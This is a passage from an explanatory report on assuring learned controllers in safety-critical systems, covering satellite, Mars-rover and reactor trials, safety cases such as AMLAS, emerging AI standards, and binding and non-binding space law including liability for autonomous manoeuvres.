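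NASA stopped the first run and started a shorter one on 21 May. Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives and responded correctly to several simulated faults, including a thruster that would not fire. The experiment showed that software could plan and carry out a spacecraft's activities, and that extensive testing could miss a serious timing fault. Learned controllers run inside conventional software that can have the same kind of fault, so a proof about the neural network alone would not rule out such a fault.

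### LeLaR's control of a small satellite

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 30 October 2025, a controller trained through reinforcement learning turned and pointed a satellite in orbit for the first time. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and was built by the University of Würzburg and TU Berlin. An earlier project planned to let a learned component adjust a conventional controller's commands on an ESA satellite, but full AI control never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

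LeLaR's neural network commanded InnoCube's three reaction wheels directly, once a second. Its 39 inputs included the pointing error, the satellite's rotation and the wheel speeds. The researchers trained it only in simulation, and the final stage lasted a billion one-second steps, equivalent to nearly 32 years of flight. They varied the satellite's mass distribution, starting rotation and magnetic disturbances so that the network would not depend on a single model of the satellite.

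A set of limits called the Safety Cage protected the satellite. It capped two wheels at 1,500 revolutions per minute and the third at 700, although they could physically reach about 16,400. A separate monitor would turn the controller off if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees per second around any axis. Experiments without live supervision could last no more than 15 minutes.

The wheel limits gave much of the protection by themselves. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, the turning rate that a wheel can produce is:

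satellite's turning rate = wheel speed × wheel's moment of inertia / satellite's moment of inertia

At their speed limits, the first two wheels could turn InnoCube at about 12 degrees per second, well below the shutdown threshold. The third could turn it at about 24 degrees per second because the satellite's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to turn, is much smaller around its long axis. The monitor was therefore still needed for that wheel. A shutdown would have been safe because InnoCube's solar panels collect enough power even when the satellite tumbles.

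The first test took place during a nine-minute pass over the ground station. The network brought the measured pointing error below 1 degree on every axis in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded manoeuvre. In December, the researchers ran sequences of turns with a version retrained to stay within the new limits. The measured error again settled below 1 degree after every turn, but took longer to do so in orbit than in simulation.

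| Seven consecutive turns, 17 December 2025 | Simulation | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to settle | 14 s | 44 s |
| Longest time to settle | 38 s | 96 s |
| Average time to settle | 34 s | 66 s |

Some of the difference came from the reaction wheels. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands after being switched on. At low speeds, wheels sometimes failed to respond, and their speed readings could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The simulator included none of these faults, yet the network recovered each time the wheels started working again, which is evidence that it could tolerate some faults absent from its training.

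The InnoCube experiment shows that the network could bring the measured pointing error close to zero, but not that the satellite pointed within 1 degree of a chosen star. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the researchers calculated its direction by adding up the rotation measured by its gyroscopes. If a gyroscope were wrong by 0.01 degrees per second, the calculated direction would drift by 1.2 degrees in two minutes, and the controller would follow the drift without any error appearing in the data.

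It also does not show that the network was better than conventional control. InnoCube's existing controller settled within 1 degree in only three of seven turns in one test and two of six in another, but its designers needed only 17-degree accuracy for the satellite's most demanding task and had not tuned it for precision. The existing controller also gave smoother commands than the network.

The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (Djebko and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 turns by the learned controllers, all successful. This is too little evidence for its conclusion that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". Even if the turns were independent and typical of future use, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure in the next turn would be 17 per cent. The Safety Cage never had to shut the controller down, so the flight also did not test whether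 the shutdown would work in orbit.

### AI-planned drives on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that a generative AI model had planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, announced the results in January 2026.

The model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, ran on Earth. It analyzed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a series of waypoints for the rover to follow. Before sending the drive commands to Mars, JPL's engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

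The model had limited authority over the "AI-planned drive". It replaced part of the work of human route planners, but people decided whether to send the plan, and the rover's own navigation software drove between waypoints. People reviewed the plan before the drive began, so the communication delay did not prevent human review.

Anthropic's account mentions one correction. Rover camera images that the model had not been given showed sand ripples beside a narrow stretch of the route, so the drivers divided that stretch into shorter steps. The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce usable routes when engineers check them. A record of every route that engineers changed or rejected, with their reasons, would show how much safety depended on the checks.

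### Staged increases in authority

The six trials differ more in authority and protection than their common description as "AI control" implies.

| Trial | What the software could do | What protected the equipment | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling, 2018 | Set targets | Checks by local controls; operators could take over | Months | Energy savings of about 30% |
| Tokamak, 2022 | Set coil voltages directly | Short discharges in a research machine | Seconds at a time | Held several plasma shapes |
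| PUR-1, 2026 | Moved an auxiliary rod; the learned model's part is unclear | The reactor's separate safety system | Not published | Steady power without manual rod movements |
| Remote Agent, 1999 (no learned component) | Planned and commanded spacecraft activities | Ground staff could restore the usual software | Two runs within five days | Met its objectives after one deadlock |
| LeLaR, 2025 | Commanded reaction wheels directly | Wheel limits, automatic shutdown and a time limit | Up to 15 minutes at a time | Measured pointing error below 1° |
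| Perseverance, 2025 | Proposed routes | Simulation, human review and the rover's navigation software | Two drives | 456 metres driven |

One objection is that such trials show feasibility but not safety. Most were short, and their organisers chose equipment or conditions in which a failure would do little harm. By the 3/T rule, an hour without a dangerous failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is still about 300,000 times the SIL 1 limit. The cooling trial lasted much longer, but its published results are about energy rather than safety.

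The usual reply is that engineers earned trust in earlier automation by increasing its authority in stages. In 1965, for example, a British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight, in conditions that would have allowed the pilots to land by hand. Airlines began using automatic landing routinely in fog only in the following decade. The early landings gave engineers a record of interventions and of small errors that pilots could still correct.

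That record was only part of the safety case. British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, and showing this from the landing record alone would have taken about 30 million landings without an accident. The Trident also had three parallel control channels, so that two could outvote a faulty third. Engineers could analyse how each channel might fail, but neither this analysis nor the voting is easy to apply to a neural network.

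It is still better to introduce a learned component in stages, because engineers can use what they measure at each stage to prepare for the next. Suppose an AI advises a plant's operators for a year and they reject 20 recommendations as unsafe. If the AI then receives direct control, engineers should expect at least 20 unsafe commands a year, since operators may also have accepted some bad advice without noticing. This estimate helps engineers decide how reliable the monitor has to be.

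The AI may also behave differently once its commands affect the plant, as happened in El-Genk and Schriener's simulated reactor. A year of good performance in an advisory role therefore justifies a limited trial of direct control, with the operator and conventional controls still in place, but not an immediate move to unsupervised operation.

LeLaR's researchers gave the AI more control in small steps. They first ran it during live passes, with two wheels limited to 1,000 revolutions per minute and the third to 500. They later raised the limits and allowed unsupervised runs of up to 15 minutes. They plan longer experiments in which the AI also controls the satellite's magnetic coils to slow the wheels.

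Staging provides evidence of safety only if operators decide in advance what record would justify the next increase and what event would make them reverse the last one. They also need to count blocked commands, human interventions and near misses. A major retraining should usually send the system back to an earlier stage. At PUR-1, a sensible next stage would be running the proposed tests with faulty sensors and lost connections while the AI still controls only the auxiliary rod.

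## How safety cases, standards and certification judge the evidence

Before a learned component is allowed to control equipment, someone has to decide whether the tests, proofs and trials together justify this. In many high-hazard industries, the developer or operator sets out the reasoning in a safety case, and a regulator or another independent body examines it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Offshore operators had to produce them after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people (NCC Group, 2026). British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to choose how to meet them, so operators have to show that their choices work.

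### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants a learned component to control the pressure in a vessel that already has an independent shutdown system. A small part of its safety case might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Dangerous overpressure will occur no more than once in 1,000 years |
| Argument | It requires the controller to trigger the shutdown system and that system to fail. One trigger a year, multiplied by one failure in 1,000 triggers, gives one event in 1,000 years, if the two have no common cause of failure |
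| Evidence | Three plant-years without a trigger; 3,000 simulated emergencies without a shutdown failure; a wiring check showing separate sensors |
| Counter-evidence | The controller triggered the shutdown system twice during one simulated cold start |

The argument links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. The three plant-years support only the trigger rate, and the claim that the two systems fail independently rests mainly on the wiring check. If a reviewer finds that both systems share a power supply, the multiplication is no longer valid, however many tests the company has run. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for a general-purpose AI system because it links a claim of no new cyberattack risk directly to evidence, with no argument in between.

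The company can respond to the cold-start result by correcting the controller and repeating the tests, having operators perform cold starts by hand, or claiming a higher accident rate and checking whether that is still acceptable. Whichever it chooses, the original result should stay in the safety case so that reviewers can judge the response.

### AMLAS and the wildfire detector

The University of York developed the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the safety argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem late.

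*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies all six stages to a system designed to watch Oregon for wildfires from eight small satellites. A neural network on each satellite marks burning areas in images, and the satellite sends the fire's location to the ground as a short text alert. An alert is about 5 kilobytes, compared with 20 megabytes for a full image, so it reaches the fire service sooner than an image would.

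| AMLAS stage | What developers do | Wildfire example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Locate fires within 200 metres, find 95% of them, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month |
| 2. Safety requirements | Restate these in terms that engineers can test | Mark no point more than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside a fire, across listed land types, fire sizes, cloud levels and seasons |
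| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Mainly satellite images of South America from 2018, plus some of Oregon |
| 4. Learning | Justify the choice of model and test it internally | 8 missed fires and no false alarms in 1,000 small image tiles |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on independent data | Images gathered by another organisation |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component within the whole system | Simulated passes over Oregon with hardware in the loop |

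The system also had to warn emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. The team did not assign this requirement to the network because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how quickly the alert reaches the ground.

The network failed on every urban image in the independent set, all from Greater Tokyo, because it reported many fires that did not exist. The developers had noted at the data stage that their training labels might mark intense urban heat as fire. They concluded that the network was unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use. The network also failed on one rural or industrial image because the marked area did not line up with the fire, and the team had not yet found out why.

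Because Hawkins and colleagues published their reasoning, outsiders can look for other weaknesses. The team took its limit of 52 false alarms a month from the average for NASA's existing fire-alert service across the whole United States, but applied it to Oregon, which has about 2.6 per cent of the country's area. Oregon's share by area would be only one or two a month, though a state with many wildfires might reasonably have more.

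The independent images also showed only fires smaller than 30 metres or larger than 100 metres. The requirements excluded the smallest fires but included those between 30 and 90 metres, so the independent test did not cover two of the three fire sizes for which the team claimed good performance.

The internal test is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. By the 3/T rule, finding no false alarms in 1,000 tiles is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000. The satellites would process an image of about 1,400 tiles every five seconds. With 3 false alarms per 1,000 tiles, nearly every image would contain one, and the system would exceed its monthly allowance of false alarms in less than five minutes of imaging.

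The deployment tests were inconclusive. The team had planned to compare the results with NASA's service, but the two sets of images came from different times, so people judged the detections by eye. They counted no false alarms when they judged ambiguous cases generously, 27 when moderately strict, and 96 when very strict. Hawkins and colleagues call the last result a marginal failure, although 96 is nearly twice the monthly limit. The count also came from simulated passes rather than a month of operation.

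The evidence that the network finds fires is much better. On the strictest count, it detected 921 and missed 7. The component had not been to space when the team published the case, and it is meant to alert people rather than command equipment. A controller would need additional evidence about how its commands affect the physical system.

### Two nuclear rehearsals

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) tried out the approach on a hypothetical AI system for nuclear plants. The NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the exercise, which brought together about 30 regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists from seven countries in Toronto in October 2025. The system would monitor real-time data from many sensors for abnormal behaviour. Operators could use its findings to catch faults early, plan maintenance, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

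The last use relies on the AI the most. Suppose a component must stay below 350 degrees and operators run it at 330 to leave room for undetected faults. If they trust the AI to catch those faults, they might run it at 345. A missed fault that adds 10 degrees would have been harmless at 330 but would take the component past its limit at 345, even though the AI never sends a command.

Participants in the International RegLab Project built a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* identifies explainability and data as the main weaknesses.

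Participants concluded that explaining the AI's output was not enough for uses with high safety consequences. An engineer can check an explanation that the AI flagged a pump because its vibration rose, but that explanation does not show whether the AI would notice a fault that leaves vibration unchanged. The plant therefore still needs defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), one suggestion was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model.

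Participants wanted evidence that the training data represented the plant, because even a large dataset can be unrepresentative. They suggested independent checks, records of where the data came from, and tight limits to stop the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They also recommended developing guidance on how to verify nuclear AI, which suggests that the industry does not yet have an agreed method.

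Regulators, companies and technologists reached these conclusions together, so they are not a regulatory ruling. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* states that the exercises do not endorse any technology or provide a shortcut through existing approval procedures.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a similar exercise using applications that companies were considering. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a mock case with three main claims: the requirements are good enough, the system initially meets them, and it continues to meet them.

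In one application, a neural network would screen X-ray images of welds, and a person would check every image it flagged for serious defects but only a sample of those it cleared. The target was to detect at least 90 per cent of serious defects, with 95 per cent confidence. Finding all of 29 independently chosen defects would be enough to show this. But good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, and the developers had trained and tested their models only on images of defects. Testing only on defects gives little evidence of how often the models would reject a sound weld.

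Another application would sort radioactive waste. The existing manual process had made no errors in categorising waste, while the AI's detection performance was about 80 per cent. A separate gamma detector would check the items the AI identified. If it checked only those items, it could catch wrong identifications but not items the AI missed.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts could not fit within British nuclear regulation, but it did not approve them. Research it commissioned had found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that operators could use AI successfully in many nuclear applications if they combined it with other technology.

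### What the technical standards require

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Functional safety and AI systems*, known as TR 5469, in 2024. It distinguishes three uses of AI around safety functions:

- **AI inside a safety function.** For example, a network stops a machine when it sees a hand. Developers need evidence that the network itself is dependable.
- **Conventional protection around an AI.** A pressure switch, for instance, shuts down equipment that an AI controls. The main evidence concerns the switch and its independence.
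- **AI as a development tool.** An engineer might use it to write the code for a safety function. The AI is absent during operation, so reviewers can examine the finished code by established methods.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three groups by how well engineers can assure them. Existing safety standards are enough for the first group, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are adequate for the third. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read line by line might belong to the first group, while a large neural network would belong to the second or third. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements for a product to meet. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them.

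European space projects have a similar gap. According to ECSS, its software-quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems, so each project has had to define its own rules for AI. The ECSS machine learning handbook of November 2024 gives guidance on choosing and checking data, training and testing models, and placing them inside a "safety cage". The handbook distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones so that a monitor can intervene in time. It does not cover Category A software, the most critical kind, whose failure could kill people.

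The standard ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, which ECSS (2025) listed as planned or in production in October 2025, covers machine-learning software engineering, verification and validation. Space agencies can write the requirements of an ECSS standard into a contract, whereas a handbook contains only advice.

In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing ED-324/ARP6983, which sets out how to develop and assure aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

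The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a process called learning assurance. Tan notes that EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (level 2). Learning assurance is W-shaped because it joins two V-shaped sequences, each running from requirements or design down to construction and back up through testing.

The first V covers the trained model. Developers define its requirements and operating domain, collect suitable data, train the model, and check how well it performs on new data. The second V covers the version that will run on the aircraft. Developers convert the model for the aircraft's hardware, check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour too much, and test it within the complete system. The second V also matters for spacecraft, because engineers may have to compress a network to fit a small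 processor.

In November 2025, EASA put forward NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications and accepted ways of complying. It covers AI trustworthiness in general, and a later proposal would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

| Document | What it asks of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Identify how AI relates to the safety function | Published in 2024, without requirements |
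| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Meet requirements for AI in functional safety | Planned successor to TR 5469 |
| ECSS machine learning handbook | Check data and models, and use a safety cage | Published in November 2024 as guidance |
| ECSS-E-ST-40-02C | Follow requirements for machine-learning software | Planned or in production in October 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Follow a development process for learned components | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
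| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Show that an AI system is trustworthy | Proposal from November 2025 |

Aviation's work matters for spacecraft because the space industry is already borrowing from it. The ECSS handbook uses EASA's classification of AI and draws on early results from aviation standards groups. The basic problems are also the same in power plants and on grids. In all these fields, developers have to define the operating domain, show that the data cover it, and check the version of the model that runs on the real equipment.

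Aviation's methods transfer only partly to spacecraft and critical infrastructure. An aircraft manufacturer can spread the cost of gathering evidence over hundreds of similar aircraft, and mechanics can inspect each one between flights. A space probe is often the only one of its kind. Many plants also differ from one another, so a utility cannot assume that data from one plant apply to another.

A larger gap is that most of this guidance is for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Hawkins and colleagues focus on it in AMLAS, though they think some stages could help with other methods. Both of ONR's applications used supervised learning, and the ECSS handbook adds only unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. But the controllers that moved reactor drums in simulation, shaped plasma in a tokamak and turned the InnoCube satellite all learned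 by trial and error. Their actions during training largely determined which examples they saw, so assessors would have to examine the simulator and the scoring rule as closely as they would a data set. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for this kind of learning.

### What an approval covers

A company may describe its AI as "certified" when the certificate covers only its procedures. Aviation separates several kinds of approval.

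| Subject of approval | Aviation example | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| A process or organisation | Approval of a company to design aircraft | Whether a particular design is safe |
| A product | Type certificate for an aircraft model | Whether an airline can operate it safely |
| An operator | Air operator certificate for an airline | Whether the airline is ready for a more demanding operation |
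| A particular use | Permission to land in thick fog | Whether the same equipment is safe in other uses |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate of compliance is useful evidence about the organisation running a power plant, but it does not show that a particular AI controller keeps a boiler below its pressure limit.

Approval for one use does not automatically carry over to another. ONR expects operators to reassess the safety case when they move an AI to a new application, partly because the training data may no longer be relevant. The InnoCube controller, for example, learned to turn one small satellite, and a satellite with a different mass distribution would respond differently to the same wheel commands. Engineers could reuse much of the training method and some of the lessons, but they would have to show again that the controller works on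 the new satellite.

Responsibility can become unclear when a contractor supplies the AI. ONR holds that legal accountability for a nuclear site stays with its operator, who must understand how the AI can fail. But suppliers may regard their training data or model as trade secrets. The operator therefore needs a contract that guarantees access to the evidence before the plant depends on the system.

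### What retraining does to an approval

An approval normally covers a fixed design. A retrained network is a new version, so it needs fresh evidence about its behaviour even if its code, inputs and purpose are the same.

Much of the safety case may remain valid after the controller changes. If the plant has not changed, most of its hazards are the same, and a wiring check on the shutdown system still holds. So does the evidence that the monitor's physical limits are correct, but engineers have to measure again how often the controller reaches those limits.

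According to ONR, operators do not need to repeat every test after every change, but they should have a method for working out which parts of the safety case a change affects. Replacing a temperature sensor with another of the same model might require only a calibration check and a short test. Adding a year of data that includes a new fuel or a different pump could affect the operating domain, the data requirements and the model's behaviour.

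Even if the model does not change, its inputs can also drift outside the conditions that its safety case describes, so operators have to monitor the inputs as well as the version number.

Regulators can handle planned updates by approving the update procedure in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes which changes it may make, how it will test them, and what results they must achieve. A power company could propose to retrain a small controller each month using the same network design and inputs. It would repeat the proofs, run fresh tests, and keep the new version in an advisory role for a week before giving it control. Changes outside that plan would need a separate review.

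The fresh tests are important because a developer who tries enough versions may eventually pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing a certain test. If a developer trains 20 unsafe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

A developer who submits only the version that passed could appear to have strong evidence, so reviewers need to know how many versions failed. Independent testers should also keep some data that the developers have never seen. In the wildfire project, the developers did not know which of the independent images contained fires.

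An AI that keeps learning during operation is even harder to assure, because there may be no fixed version to test. ONR excluded continuous learning from its exercise. Winther and Fredriksen's proposal to let an AI keep learning is plausible only because their design includes independent protection that keeps the plant safe whatever the AI learns.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Critics have also long complained of "paper safety", in which writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise with little effect on the system.

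Both problems contributed to the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

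Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning about general-purpose AI and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence. Engineers should start the case before they design the system and update it until they retire the system, so that the hazards they find can still change the design. A company that writes its case just before release is more likely to use it to defend decisions already made.

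Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 (2021) addresses confirmation bias more directly by requiring developers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might be wrong. The safety case records each defeater and how the developers dealt with it. For the wildfire detector, one defeater might be that the network mistakes hot roofs for fires, which the results from Tokyo would confirm.

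Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose reviewers think a grid controller is equally likely to be safe or unsafe in heatwaves. A safe controller would pass a spring test 99 per cent of the time, but an unsafe one would pass 90 per cent of the time, because spring rarely exposes the fault. A pass therefore raises the probability that the controller is safe only from 50 to 52 per cent. If the test were instead run in a heatwave, and an unsafe controller passed only 5 per cent of the time, a pass would raise that probability to 95 per cent. A developer could fill hundreds of pages with spring results and still learn little about heatwaves.

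These probabilities are often guesses, and people biased towards a system may also guess in its favour. Searching for defeaters has a similar limit, because people can't record a danger they haven't imagined. Assurance 2.0 still depends on people to challenge the reasoning, though it makes this easier to do.

Setting pass criteria before seeing the results leaves less room for bias. Tan did this in a trial of AI-assisted design for part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses were favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of the standard set beforehand. The stress criteria therefore did not pass automatically and went to an engineer for judgement.

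Independent reviewers can find mistakes that the developers missed, as the wildfire project's second team did. But Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had not done its job properly. Reviewers need access to the raw evidence, enough time and knowledge to examine it, and the power to delay or reject the system. Their pay should not depend on whether they approve it.

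Having several language models review a safety case provides less independent scrutiny than the number of models suggests. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, even among accurate models from different companies. If three models approve an argument, they may all have missed the same flaw.

Some AI researchers have proposed that a regulator review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. A separate team could still search for counter-evidence and add it to the safety case, giving reviewers both sides in one document.

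The criticism that following a process does not prove safety also applies to standards. A developer could complete every step in AMLAS or ED-324 and still choose the wrong requirement, as the wildfire team may have done with its false-alarm limit. Feakins and colleagues defend process evidence by pointing to aircraft engines, which they say are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, with testing as only one part of the safety argument.

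The accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe supports that defence for conventional aircraft software. Nobody has a comparable record for learned components, and some of the standards that would define the process are still drafts. Process records can show that developers checked their data and kept their test sets separate, but they cannot yet replace direct evidence of how often a learned controller fails.

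## Non-binding international principles and binding rules

An operator can ignore a technical standard unless a licence, contract or statute requires it. Most of what governments have written specifically about AI in control systems is soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and declarations that states or agencies endorse but nobody is legally bound to follow. Binding rules already govern reactors, grids and satellites, but most of them predate any proposal to put a learned component in control.

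### What the non-binding documents recommend

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published the most detailed guidance for industrial plants on 3 December 2025. They tell operators to ask first whether established technology would meet the need. They advise operators that do use AI to limit its active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

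The agencies want data pushed out of the control network so that the AI has no lasting access to that network. They want the AI's decisions logged under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines, which would help investigators reconstruct an accident. They also say operators should negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain where a product contains AI, let operators choose when to switch it off, and warn them if it can give improper advice.

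Much of this is sensible, but an operator could follow it and still choose a very low standard. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The company sets goals of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but says only that false alarms should be "rare". The agencies state that every action under the document is voluntary and that the document does not override existing legal duties.

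The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators' paper of September 2024 is also non-binding. Its statement that nobody can yet quantify an AI component's probability of failure creates a problem for reactor safety analysis, which multiplies such probabilities together. Suppose a pump fails once in ten years, an AI should correct the disturbance, and a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands acts if the AI does not. The yearly frequency of an uncontrolled disturbance is:

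0.1 × P(AI fails) × 10⁻⁴

If the AI failed once in 100 attempts, the result would be 10⁻⁷. Without a defensible failure rate, an analyst can assume that the AI always fails, which gives 10⁻⁵. The plant may still be acceptable on that basis, but the analyst then gives the AI no credit for safety.

NIST's guidance is at an earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley announced in April 2026 that NIST would develop a profile, a version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework adapted to critical infrastructure. The profile should help operators turn broad aims such as trustworthiness into requirements for their suppliers. Operators can make these requirements enforceable by including them in supply contracts, even though the profile itself is not binding.

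For spacecraft, the main soft law is the UN's 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. A working group spent more than a decade on them before their adoption in 2019, according to Payload's *COPUOS update on sustainable use of space*. Two are especially relevant to satellites that steer themselves. Martinez (2026) explains in *COPUOS at a turning point* that guideline B.1 covers sharing operators' contact details and information about space objects and orbital events, and that guideline B.4 covers checking for possible collisions throughout controlled flight.

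Less than three months after the guidelines were adopted, a paging fault left SpaceX's operator unaware of the rising risk of a collision with ESA's Aeolus. The guidelines identified the right problem, but exchanging contact details does not ensure that anyone receives a message. The guidelines also do not settle which of two manoeuvrable satellites should give way.

### AI at the UN space committee in 2026

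AI was a minor topic at the 2026 meetings of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), the programme published by the UN's space office, lists working groups on the space treaties and on space resources, but none on AI. According to a machine-made transcript of the April session, United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Luxembourg mentioned its support for commercial initiatives that use AI.

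UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) lists the documents for the full committee's June session, and none has a title about AI control of spacecraft. One side event covered the use of AI-driven digital twins to make infrastructure on Earth more resilient to disasters.

New guidelines on autonomous manoeuvres would need the agreement of all 110 committee members. In June the committee could not adopt its own report. Martinez attributes the slow progress to political tension, the committee's growth and a UN cash shortage that cut the session from eight days to seven. An expert group trying to put guidelines B.1 and B.4 into practice could not agree on draft recommendations.

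A dispute over the phrase "developing countries" had already affected the technical subcommittee in February. The United States had rejected the phrase, which China and others wanted to keep. The United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Scientific and Technical Subcommittee* shows that delegates turned to a short procedural report that left out national views.

A new treaty is even less likely. In April, the US delegation told the Legal Subcommittee that the existing framework was effective and needed no further binding agreements, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegation was willing to discuss non-binding principles and guidance.

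### Liability for an autonomous manoeuvre

The main binding rules for space are much older. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. This duty still applies when a company lets software steer its satellite.

The treaty does not define continuing supervision, so each state decides what it means through its own laws and licences. A regulator cannot approve each manoeuvre if the satellite acts between radio contacts, but it could limit the size of manoeuvres, require a way to disable autonomous manoeuvring, and inspect records of what the software did. Malaysia told the Legal Subcommittee that its space law, fully enforced since January 2025, provides for authorisation and continuing supervision, with committees for licensing and accident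 investigation.

The 1972 Liability Convention sets out when a launching state must pay for damage. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for or arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The question of liability could arise if an AI raises the orbit of a satellite launched by state A to avoid debris and puts it in the path of state B's satellite.

| Result | Liability | What the claimant must show |
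|---|---|---|
| A's satellite later falls and damages a house or an aircraft in flight | Absolute | A's space object caused the damage |
| The collision damages B's satellite in orbit | Based on fault | A, or people for whom it is responsible, caused the damage through fault |
| Wreckage from the collision damages property on the ground in state C | Absolute, shared by A and B | A's and B's space objects caused the damage |

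Whether a person or a neural network chose the manoeuvre makes no difference to liability for damage on the ground, but it matters a great deal for damage in orbit. The convention does not define fault, and only states and people can be at fault, so B has to find a human mistake behind the AI's decision. For example, the operator may have skipped tests, or A's regulator may have issued a licence without examining the operator's tests. The best evidence would be in logs that A's operator controls.

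Soft law could help B prove fault. Although Guideline B.4 creates no legal duty, an operator that never checked for collisions would find it hard to argue that it had followed accepted practice. But if A's operator had tested the AI well, checked the manoeuvre and shared its plan, B might be unable to prove fault and would then have to bear its own loss.

Nobody knows how a claims commission would decide such a case. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris on the ground in Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. When a dead Russian satellite and a working American one collided in orbit in 2009, neither state brought a claim under the convention.

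Soft law is also adding detail to the Outer Space Treaty's duty to share information. Article XI requires states to tell the UN about their space activities as far as is feasible and practicable. In April 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, a working group broadly agreed on a voluntary template for these reports and hopes to finish it in 2027. Adding a field for autonomous manoeuvring would be a small change, but states could leave it blank.

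### The EU's AI Act and proposed Space Act

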